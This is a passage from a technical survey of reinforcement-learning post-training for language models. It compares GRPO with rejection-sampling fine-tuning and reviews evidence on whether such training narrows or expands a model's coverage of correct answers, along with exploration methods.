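The outcome result was almost certain in advance. The run drew about 4.1 million responses, about 500,000 of them for the four centres. At a probability of 10^(−12) per response, the chance that even one of these was correct is less than one in a million. The simulation does show that training on the other 28 centres didn't help with these four, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone.

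They also drew 64 responses to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and from its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile over most of the range, but for small enough ε both estimates were zero. That fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since a model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 4.6%. Testing whether real training runs have such a threshold would require far more samples per problem.

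### Learning in shorter pieces

A process reward can make the number of draws depend on the probability of a single token instead of a whole response. Foster and colleagues show that outcome rewards can sometimes do the same. Their multi-turn algorithm works backwards from the last token, fitting separate weights for each position and restarting generation from saved prefixes. It needs a number of draws polynomial in the largest ratio of the optimal model's probability for a single next token to the base model's. This ratio can be 2 when C_max is 2^N.

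The result requires the optimal model to be linear token by token, and the lock breaks this condition if the features record only a digit and its position. The optimal model gives extra probability to the right next digit after a correct prefix, but to no digit after a wrong prefix, because the reward is then out of reach. One set of weights per position can't produce both behaviours. The same lock satisfies the margin condition with γ = 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, so the two theorems don't contradict each other.

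Some tasks also split into smaller tasks of the same kind. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies computations that update a state step by step, such as keeping a running total. It assumes the next state depends only on the current state and the next input, and that the checker can mark shorter versions of the task. The learner masters short blocks, joins them, and retrains on the blocks where it fails. Coverage then matters only over the length of a block.

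Suppose the base model gets each step right with probability 0.9. A task of 1,000 steps is entirely right about once in 6 × 10^45 attempts, but a block of 20 steps is right about once in eight. The coverage terms in their bound then add up to about 420, which is multiplied by the complexity of the model class and some logarithms. Since the checker can mark the state at the end of any block, the learner has something close to a process reward every 20 steps. A checker that only accepts or rejects a finished proof doesn't provide this intermediate feedback.

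### Why exploration looked so much cheaper

XPO's guarantee for sharpening doesn't depend on coverage at all. It is compatible with the k^N barrier because the feedback, the assumed structure and the costs all differ:

| | XPO for sharpening | SpannerSampling | Policy gradient, outcome reward | Policy gradient, process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Exact likelihood of any response | Reward for each submitted response | Right or wrong for a whole response | Right or wrong for each prefix |
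| Structure | Small SEC, as in linear models with known features | Reward differences linear in d features, seen only after a draw | Token-level margin | Token-level margin |
| Cost in the bound | Responses drawn and scored | Rewards and draws, separately | Reward queries | Reward queries |
| Effect of the base model | None | C_max, on draws only | 1/LQ(ε), up to k^N | N/LQ_token(ε), up to Nk |

The feedback matters most for the lock, where a wrong combination rules out only itself. In the sphere example, even poor responses helped to locate the best one.

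Suppose instead that the lock showed how many of the 20 digits were right, without saying which. This is still a score for the whole response, but it is linear in 200 features, one for each digit at each position. By changing one digit at a time and watching the count, the learner could open the lock from any starting combination in fewer than 200 tries. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) cites a related result for learning from fixed data. When every step has a reward, learning from the sum of the rewards is no harder than learning from the individual rewards. The original lock therefore takes exponentially many tries because nearly every response gets the same reward, not simply because the reward comes at the end.

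Exploration can't overcome an all-or-nothing reward without further structure. If any combination might open the ordinary lock, the learner would need about 10^20 features to express the reward as a linear function, and the number of samples in XPO's guarantee grows with the number of features.

In the earlier example with a million responses and one special feature, XPO's second model produced the special response at once. The sample count in XPO's theorem includes that draw but not the work of finding the model. With a single feature, finding the model is easy, and Foster and colleagues' lower bound doesn't rule this out because e^(β²d/2) is then close to 1. With thousands of features that the learner can't see in advance, finding the right model can take as long as waiting for the base model to produce the response by chance.

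## Experiments that give both methods the same samples

The bounds so far are guarantees and worst cases, and two methods can compare quite differently in an actual training run. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) directly compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which is supervised fine-tuning on sampled responses that a checker marks correct. Both methods got the same prompts and checker, and in two of the three comparisons they also got the same number of sampled responses.

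### How each method uses a batch

RFT resembles SFT-Sharpening, but it uses the checker instead of the self-reward and keeps every correct response instead of one per prompt. Basic RFT draws all its responses from the base model before training. Iterated RFT repeats the procedure, sampling in each round from the model the previous round produced.

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt from the current model and gives each response an advantage:

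A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

An update raises the log-probability of a response in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. Older methods such as PPO train a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the average reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second model would need.

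For groups of eight responses and a reward of 1 or 0, the weights are:

| Right responses out of 8 | GRPO, each right response | GRPO, each wrong response | GRPO, all right responses together | RFT, all right responses together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 8 |

RFT gives the most weight to prompts that the model already solves every time. GRPO gives those prompts no weight, and it gives a prompt with one success as much total weight as a prompt with seven.

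The full GRPO objective also limits how far repeated updates on one batch can move each token's probability, and it can include a KL penalty. Chaudhry made one update per batch and set the penalty to zero, so each update was essentially the weighted sum described here.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) derive a similar weighted sum and conclude that GRPO amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples. They report that such fine-tuning performs about as well as GRPO on GSM8K and on Countdown, a number puzzle, when it uses both right and wrong responses. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning never lowers the probability of a wrong response. Their result therefore doesn't show whether RFT, which trains only on successes, can match GRPO.

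### The counting task

Chaudhry took the task and most of the GRPO recipe from *Learning from Less* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with little data. In each problem, the model has to filter and transform a range of integers and answer with one number. In one of the hard test problems, it has to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median. The six resulting values are 46, 652, 675, 4201, 61 and 4032, and the answer is 652, the lower of the two middle values.

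The base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion parameters, and both methods trained it with low-rank adaptation. Chaudhry drew eight responses to each problem from this model and called the problem easy if at least six were right, medium if two to five were, and hard otherwise. There were three training sets:

- Easy: 100 easy prompts.
- Mixed: 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard prompts.
- Curated: the 73 mixed prompts on which between one and seven of the eight responses were right.

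For RFT, Chaudhry drew 192 responses per prompt from the base model, or 19,200 for a set of 100 prompts. GRPO also drew 19,200, over 300 steps with eight prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. On the curated set of 73 prompts, GRPO still drew 19,200 responses, but RFT had only the 14,016 drawn for those prompts.

Each combination of method and training set had three runs with different random seeds. Chaudhry did not tune GRPO, but did tune RFT to avoid comparing GRPO with a badly tuned alternative. The tuning covered nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes on each set, 27 runs in all, and Chaudhry kept the combination that did best on separate validation problems.

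The two methods used different amounts of computation on the same samples. On the mixed set, the three GRPO runs took 27 GPU-hours and the three final RFT runs took 7, not counting RFT's initial sampling. On the easy set, RFT took longer than GRPO (21 hours versus 15.5) because it made eight passes over nearly 14,000 correct responses.

### GRPO's lead

The main test had 300 new problems, 100 from each difficulty level. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

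| | Base model | Easy set | Mixed set | Curated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, greedy decoding | 67.3 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| GRPO, greedy decoding | 67.3 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| GRPO's lead over RFT, in points (95% interval) | | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |
| RFT, sampling at temperature 1 | 42.5 | 53.5 | 54.4 | 51.2 |
| GRPO, sampling at temperature 1 | 42.5 | 70.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
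| GRPO on hard problems only, greedy decoding | 29.0 | 40.7 | 58.0 | 52.7 |

RFT barely changed greedy accuracy, while GRPO raised it by 7 to 11.5 points. Hard problems accounted for 56% of GRPO's gain after training on the easy set, 85% after training on the mixed set and 76% after training on the curated set. The RFT models solved between 23% and 30% of the hard problems, no better than the base model. The base model already scored 92% on easy problems, so neither method had much room to improve there.

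RFT raised accuracy under ordinary sampling by 9 to 12 points, but that may reflect better formatting. As a control, Chaudhry ran GRPO with a reward for any response that stated a final answer within the length limit, right or wrong. Accuracy at temperature 1 rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, above all three RFT averages, while greedy accuracy fell to 63.7%. In a second control, with a random reward, greedy accuracy fell to 47.7%. When GRPO rewarded correct answers, using the same recipe, prompts and seed, greedy accuracy reached 78.7%, so its greedy gain depended on checking the answers. Each control was a single run.

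Formatting may also explain why the gains appeared to transfer to GSM8K. GRPO raised accuracy there from 88.0% to about 93%, and the format-only reward did the same.

### Cut-off responses and comparisons added later

GRPO made responses longer, and any response that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens counted as wrong. On the main test, 8.7% of responses reached the limit after GRPO on the mixed set and 7.6% after GRPO on the curated set, compared with 2% to 3% after RFT. The limit therefore put GRPO at a disadvantage. Even if every cut-off RFT response were counted as right and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0, 7.2 and 7.8 points on the three sets.

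Chaudhry also tested the models on 200 problems with longer ranges and more steps than any training problem. GRPO led by 8.3, 3.5 and 3.0 points, but between 20% and 55% of its responses hit the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from these differences. In a later check with twice the limit, GRPO's lead with the curated set grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one.

Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and a success criterion before any training. A difference had to exceed twice the spread between seeds and have the same sign on the harder test. All three GRPO leads meet that criterion, but only the curated comparison was part of the original plan. The registered plan was to give both methods identical sampling budgets in that comparison, but GRPO used more samples. After seeing the test results, Chaudhry added the easy and mixed comparisons, where the budgets do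 match, along with iterated RFT and the truncation checks. GRPO's leads are similar on all three sets, so its extra samples probably don't explain its lead on the curated set.

GRPO gets no signal from a prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, so in effect it learns only from prompts with both right and wrong responses. In the registered plan, Chaudhry also predicted that RFT would recover most of GRPO's advantage if it trained only on those prompts. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on this curated set than on the mixed one. The same model's score could change by nearly as much, 2.3 points, between machines, so curation may not have hurt, but it didn't help.

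### What could explain the gap

The experiment can't show the value of deliberate exploration, because GRPO had no exploration bonus. There was also little left to discover. Given 64 attempts at each of the first 100 test problems, the base model solved 98% at least once, and the GRPO models about 96%. On the mixed training set, the base model's 192 responses included a correct one for 95 of the 100 prompts. RFT therefore had correct answers to learn from on nearly every prompt, but it still improved much less than GRPO.

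One possible cause of the gap is that GRPO's samples were fresher. Chaudhry ran three rounds of iterated RFT on the curated set, with 64 new responses per prompt in the second and third rounds. This raised greedy accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The estimate is rough, because iterated RFT also trained on more correct responses and took more optimisation steps, and the gain is not much larger than the variation between machines. It may also understate the benefit of fresh samples, because GRPO drew new ones 300 times. Nobody has tested RFT with new samples at every step on this task.

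Another possible explanation for GRPO's lead is the mix of data. On the mixed set, 34% of the prompts were hard, but only 7.5% of the responses that RFT kept (595 of 7,961) came from them. Limiting the number of responses kept per prompt would make the mix more even, but Chaudhry did not try it. Results on the curated set can't replace that test, because the set dropped 20 of the 34 hard prompts. The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, though, because GRPO still led by 8.4 points on the easy set, which had no hard prompts.

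GRPO also learned from wrong responses, which could matter most on the easy set. There, RFT trained only on the 72% of responses that were right. When seven of eight responses were right, GRPO gave the wrong one seven times the weight of each right one. This fits the finding that GRPO improved on hard problems after training only on easy prompts, but no run isolated the effect of wrong responses.

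A difference in learning rate is a less likely cause. GRPO's rate was five times RFT's on the curated set, but on the easy and mixed sets, the rate chosen for RFT in tuning runs was the same as GRPO's.

These results come from one synthetic task and one small model, with at most 100 training prompts. They compare accuracy at a fixed number of samples and don't measure how many more samples RFT would need to catch up. Drawing more samples for the same 100 prompts might not be enough, because the error bound for SFT-Sharpening has a term that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows.

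### Filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples

When supervised fine-tuning gets fresh samples throughout training, it comes much closer to GRPO. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested RAFT, a form of iterated RFT that draws new responses from the current model at every iteration. They also tested RAFT++, which corrects for the model's changes within an iteration and limits the size of those changes. The table gives average accuracy at temperature 1 on three sets of maths problems, after tuning of every method:

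| Model | Before training | RAFT | RAFT++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.1 | 25.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 |

RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model, and RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. In Chaudhry's experiment, also at temperature 1, single-round RFT achieved between 26% and 40% of GRPO's gain, and iterated RFT 47%.

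The most likely reasons for the difference are the fresh samples and the supply of prompts. Xiong and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts per iteration from a collection of about 860,000 and sampled four responses to each, so a hundred iterations used about 410,000 responses to as many as 102,400 different prompts. Chaudhry's RFT made several passes over the base model's responses to at most 100 prompts. Fresh samples can also correct an imbalance between easy and hard prompts in the training data. As the model gets better at hard prompts, more of its responses to them are right and enter the training data, while with a single draw, the proportions depend on the base model's success rates.

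*DeepSeekMath* had already compared RFT on samples drawn once from the starting model with RFT on samples from the current model. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model tested on two maths benchmarks, both methods did about equally well early in training, but fresh samples gave clearly better results later. This is consistent with the initial samples becoming less useful as the model changes.

In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++, which trains only on successes, improved faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The model's token choices had quickly become less random under RAFT++, which made its samples less varied. Changing the update limits to preserve more randomness improved RAFT++ late in training, even though it still trained only on successes. Failures may therefore help GRPO partly by keeping its samples varied.

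Xiong and colleagues also found that wrong responses don't always help training. They tested Reinforce, a simpler method that rewards right responses with +1 and wrong ones with −1. When all four responses to a prompt are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four without raising that of a right one. Dropping those prompts gave a large improvement. Also dropping prompts with only right responses brought Reinforce level with GRPO, at 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation added little.

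### When a checker beats imitation

There is also a theoretical case that learning from a checker's scores takes fewer samples than imitating correct responses. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare two learners that each get n responses. One imitates correct responses from an expert, without scores. The other learns from the base model's responses, right or wrong, with a score for each.

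Their reward depends on speed as well as correctness. With a budget of H tokens, a response earns one point for every token from the moment it reaches the right answer, so solving a problem about 300 tokens into a budget of 1,000 earns about 700 points. The shortfalls compared with the best expert near the base model are then

- imitation: at least about H/√n in the worst case
- learning from scores: at most about (1/c) · H · log|R| / n

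where R is the class of possible reward functions and c is explained below. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows as √H and the second stays roughly constant.

The result places two conditions on the base model. It must be heterogeneous, meaning that its token choices lead to widely varying rewards, so an imitator has to copy many different ways of reaching an answer, including slow ones. It must also produce responses clearly better than its own average with probability at least c on every prompt, which is another coverage requirement. On MATH problems, Setlur and colleagues estimate c at about a quarter of the base model's accuracy. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time would have a c of about 0.0025, which makes the second bound 400 times larger.

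Setlur and colleagues tested the prediction on a small artificial task in which a correct response had to contain a hidden sequence of five tokens. The imitation method was a form of RFT, which trained on correct responses from rejection sampling. The other method trained a verifier on scored responses and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Reinforcement learning did better, and its lead widened as the token budget and the data grew together. The result reversed with a less heterogeneous base model, which they attribute mainly to an inaccurate verifier.

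The experiments on MATH did not include reinforcement learning because of its cost. They compared fine-tuning on search traces with best-of-N selection by a trained verifier. Best-of-N was about eight times as efficient in tokens at inference and six times as efficient in training data. This supports using a verifier, but it doesn't compare two ways of training the model.

The theorem's sample count also differs from Chaudhry's. It excludes the failed draws behind each correct response the imitator trains on, and the responses reinforcement learning generates while training against the verifier. The theorem's reward favours short solutions, whereas Chaudhry's GRPO models were trained without that incentive and wrote longer ones. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation for Chaudhry's gap.

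Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why reinforcement learning should help when the only human feedback is a fixed set of ranked response pairs. The offline route trains the language model directly on the pairs with DPO. The online route first trains a reward model on the same pairs, then uses its scores on new responses to train the language model. The scores add no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same language model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions and the optimisation is exact.

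In practice, online training did better on a summarisation task, even when both methods used the same data, starting model and optimiser. Its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across several dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so its advantage does not seem to come from having more new samples.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward function takes fewer examples to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that are optimal for some simple reward function. In support, they found that a much smaller reward model chose among summaries about as well as one the size of the language model.

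They also predicted that the advantage would disappear when judging was no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the online step added only about one point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A reward model can predict that score only if it knows the human-written summary. Both results fit the hypothesis, although two-word summaries may also leave little room for any method to improve.

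Swamy and colleagues' explanation and the algorithm in Setlur and colleagues' theorem both rely on a learned judge that can score responses to prompts beyond the labelled ones. Chaudhry's GRPO had no such judge. The only outside information available to either method was the correct answers to at most 100 training prompts, and these determined the checker's mark on every response. GRPO's lead must therefore have come from which responses it sampled and how it weighted them.

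## Whether reinforcement learning in practice finds new answers

In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model already solved 98% of a sample of test problems within 64 attempts, so there were almost no new answers for reinforcement learning to find. Other researchers have tested whether reinforcement learning ever leads a model to answers that its base model almost never gives.

### Reliability and coverage

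Most of these tests compare reliability, measured by pass@1 (the average accuracy of a single sample), with coverage, measured by pass@k at a large k.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%, but the base model would also solve about 60% of the problems with 18 attempts at each, and 99.9% with 128, while the trained model stays at 60%. Sharpening, by design, pushes a model toward always giving the same response to a problem, and such a model gains nothing from more attempts.

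With a large k, a model can also succeed by lucky guessing. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in a thousand, and 1,024 random guesses include the right answer 64% of the time. To rule this out, researchers can read the working behind rare successes or use tasks that are hard to pass by luck, such as writing programs that must pass unit tests.

### Evidence that training narrows coverage

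*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with a checker. The maths experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and in maths problems with images.

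Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the working for GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but that is too few problems to conclude much.

They also tracked coverage during a training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. A loss of randomness explains only part of the fall, because the trained model still had lower coverage than the base model after they raised its temperature to match the base model's randomness. Adding a small KL penalty, which in theory keeps a model close to its starting point, left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably.

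One likely cause is that the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Even when GRPO gets no signal from a problem, updates on other problems change how the model answers it. A rare correct response can disappear this way without ever being sampled.

Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Their evidence is that the base model assigns the trained model's responses a low perplexity, meaning that it gives their tokens high probability on average. This comparison covers only two AIME problems, and because perplexity is an average, it can stay low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. If the base model gives five tokens in a 1,000-token response a probability of 0.001 each instead of nearly 1, the response's perplexity rises by only about 3.5%, but the model becomes 10^15 times less likely to produce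 it.

Direct sampling is better evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. However, a single sample was right 23.5% of the time, so the correct answers were not rare.

### Coverage on tasks with tools

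Base models have seen a lot of mathematics and code, so they might have unusually good coverage there. Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, therefore tested tasks in which a model has to call tools over several turns, such as finding and buying a product on a simulated shopping site. They compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks, using up to 128 attempts per task. The models came from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families.

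The base models needed help with the format, so Oh and colleagues gave them a simple system prompt and a more lenient parser for tool calls. On one benchmark, these changes raised the average pass@32 for eight of the models from 15% to 49%. The researchers kept each benchmark's standard set-up for the post-trained models because the changes made those models perform worse.

With this help, the base models usually had lower pass@1 but often overtook the post-trained models as the number of attempts grew. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model on the shopping benchmark, the tasks divided as follows:

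| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Here the base model overtook the post-trained one at about three attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model, the base version had still not overtaken the post-trained one at 128 attempts.

To summarise a whole curve in one number, Oh and colleagues define

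S(K) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1), summed over k from 1 to K − 1

which measures how much a model gains from retries, relative to how often it fails at first. The sharpening tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128 it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

But a positive tax doesn't always mean lost coverage. Suppose a base model solves every task on 10% of tries, and training raises this to 90%. Both models have a pass@128 of almost 100%, but S(128) falls from 0.079 to 0.009, so the tax is 0.07. The tax is positive here only because the trained model needs fewer retries. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax combines this effect with lost coverage, so the 36 positive cases can't all be counted as narrower coverage. The pass@128 figures are clearer evidence of whether coverage narrowed.

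The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the developers' post-training included other steps and they have not fully disclosed their recipes. To isolate that effect, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct themselves on two puzzle games, using PPO and GRPO. In all four combinations of game and algorithm, pass@1 rose by 16 to 37 points and pass@128 fell by 11 to 22 points.

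The models in these comparisons have at most about 35 billion parameters. Developers of the frontier systems of late 2026 don't publish most of their training methods, so outsiders can't tell whether those systems lose coverage in the same way.

### Where training does find new answers

A model can also learn to combine steps it can already perform. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task where they could check every step. A letter stands for a longer string, such as b for dff, and the model must reduce a long string to a single letter, writing out each step. They trained a small transformer from scratch on single-rule steps, then applied GRPO, rewarding the model only when its steps were correctly formatted and ended in the right letter.

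On the harder problems, the ordinary solution does not fit within the 256-token limit, so the model has to find shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can contract bae directly to a. The pre-trained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. After GRPO, 16 attempts were enough to solve the hard problems reliably. Valid shortcuts overtook single-rule steps about 12,500 iterations into training.

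This fits the theory of coverage, because the model didn't have to find a complete solution to a hard problem by chance. Ordinary steps were enough to solve 60% of the training problems, so the model could earn rewards from the start. Shortcuts learned on easier problems could then help it solve harder ones. The exponential lower bound for outcome rewards describes a worst case without such transfer.

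Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh samples from the current model. It improved faster at first and then levelled off. The model produced many shortcuts, but a lot of them were invalid steps that happened to occur in responses with the right final answer. Supervised fine-tuning copies such steps along with the rest of the response.

GRPO raises the probability of a step if it occurs in a larger share of the right responses than of the wrong ones. Suppose four of eight responses are right, and an invalid shortcut occurs in two of the right ones and three of the wrong ones. Fine-tuning on the right responses reinforces the shortcut twice, while GRPO lowers its probability because it occurs in only 50% of the right responses but 75% of the wrong ones. This plausibly explains part of GRPO's lead in Chaudhry's experiment.

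Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model, gave a similar result. After GRPO training on simplifying Boolean circuits, it found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. Abdulsalam and colleagues also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, as evidence that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

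Other controlled experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual functions that transform strings, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply unseen combinations of two functions, and the skill extended to combinations of more than two. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown generalised to puzzles with more numbers and to arithmetic expressions of unseen shapes, though some shapes remained difficult.

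Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to combine skills, and teaching it to invent new ones seems much harder. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Success on unseen combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, rose from near zero to 60–70%. Success stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. In *OMEGA* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved strongly on separate mathematical skills but did not reliably combine them. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the difference to how programs fit together, since joining two modules takes less invention than finding a new line of argument.

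The strategies a model starts with can also limit what reinforcement learning achieves. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned one model to reason forwards from the given facts, one to reason backwards from the goal, and one to pick either direction at random. Reinforcement learning then taught the third model to choose the better direction for each problem. The models that knew only one direction levelled off at about 60% and 50% accuracy on longer problems.

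### How rare a first success can be

If training needs some successes to begin with, it matters how rare they can be. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained several models to produce one exact film quotation. One reward was all-or-nothing, apart from a deduction for extra text. The other gave partial credit according to how few single-character edits would turn the response into the quotation. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation, in per cent:

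| Model | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose about twentyfold, to 10%, according to Clay and colleagues' own figures, although they describe the model as having failed entirely.

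They do not give the batch size for these runs. In other runs in the same paper, they drew eight responses per prompt. The chance of seeing no success at all, before training changes the model, is:

| Responses drawn | Success rate 3.52% | Success rate 0.48% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 96% |
| 64 | 10% | 73% |
| 800 (100 batches of eight) | less than one in a trillion | 2% |

With batches of eight, even the stronger model would have had no successes in three batches out of four, which is consistent with a slow start. Over 100 batches, it would still have had about 28 successes, and the weaker model about four. The weaker model would therefore probably have had some successes to learn from, but too few to learn quickly. On these figures, there is no sharp threshold between success rates of 0.5% and 3.5%, and a larger batch or a longer run might have changed the result.

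The two models also differ in size and generation, so the starting rate may not be the only cause. A better comparison uses the same model with and without fine-tuning. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the quotation until the model produced it 14% of the time. Training with the all-or-nothing reward then raised this rate to 98.7%, compared with 10% for the original model.

A starting success rate of 3.5% was not always enough, either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered one AIME problem correctly in 3.9% of 128 samples before training and in only 10.2% after training with an all-or-nothing reward. Training with partial credit for five steps of the solution raised the rate to 92.2%. This reward supplied a lot of outside information, because Clay and colleagues wrote the list of steps for that one problem. The experiment shows that step-by-step feedback can make up for rare successes,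 but it doesn't test whether the model could then solve other problems.

Partial credit doesn't always lead a model to the right answer. Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the same model to avoid the right answer. Its average reward then rose to about 0.6, the most it could earn without answering correctly, but it never found the right answer.

### Adding exploration to training

The method in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* adds a bonus for novelty to the checker's reward. It represents each response by a vector h, the average of the model's last-layer hidden states over the response, reduced to fewer dimensions. The bonus is

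hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ

Here λ is a small constant, I is the identity matrix, and the sum on the right runs over all the responses in the group. Suppose seven of eight responses have the vector (1, 0), the eighth has (0, 1), and λ = 1. The bonus is 1/8 for each of the seven and 1/2 for the eighth. If all eight are wrong, GRPO now raises the probability of the unusual eighth response instead of leaving the model unchanged.

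Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the bonus solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did in 256. Its coverage at large k was at least as good as the base model's, so the bonus prevented the usual loss of coverage. Training with the bonus also made responses to MATH problems less likely under the base model, whereas ordinary GRPO made them more likely.

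Of the practical methods here, this is the closest to the optimism in the theory. In linear models, the same formula measures a learner's uncertainty about a response's reward, and an optimistic learner adds that uncertainty to its reward estimate. But the practical version starts over with every batch, so it can give the bonus again to a wrong approach that the model has already tried many times. It also rewards only responses that the current model produces. XPO, by contrast, keeps all its earlier data and changes the model so that it generates untested responses.

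The same measure can be used to select which responses to check, by picking from a large pool of samples those that differ from the ones already chosen. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking over 50% more efficient on four sets of maths and programming problems. It didn't help the weakest models and sometimes hurt them, presumably because their hidden states don't reliably show which differences matter.

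In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) vary the prompt instead. For each problem, the model writes five responses to prompts that each add a different instruction, such as to look for a symmetry, and three responses to the problem alone. Reinforcement learning uses all eight. The model also learns to imitate the correct responses when given only the problem, so it doesn't need the instructions after training.

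For Qwen3-1.7B with responses of up to about 4,000 tokens, this improved average pass@1 on five maths benchmarks by 5.0% over DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Qwen3-4B did not improve, and the instructions had not raised its pass@256 before training. A developer can therefore check in advance, with little compute, whether the method is likely to help. The method adds variety from a fixed list of instructions and does not track what remains uncertain. Stronger models proposed the instructions, so some of the knowledge comes from outside the model being trained.

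Oh and colleagues vary the temperature. Their sampler estimates how often the model currently solves each training problem, then raises the temperature for hard problems and lowers it for easy ones. This also adds variety without aiming at any particular untested response. The results on their two puzzle games, averaged over five runs, were:

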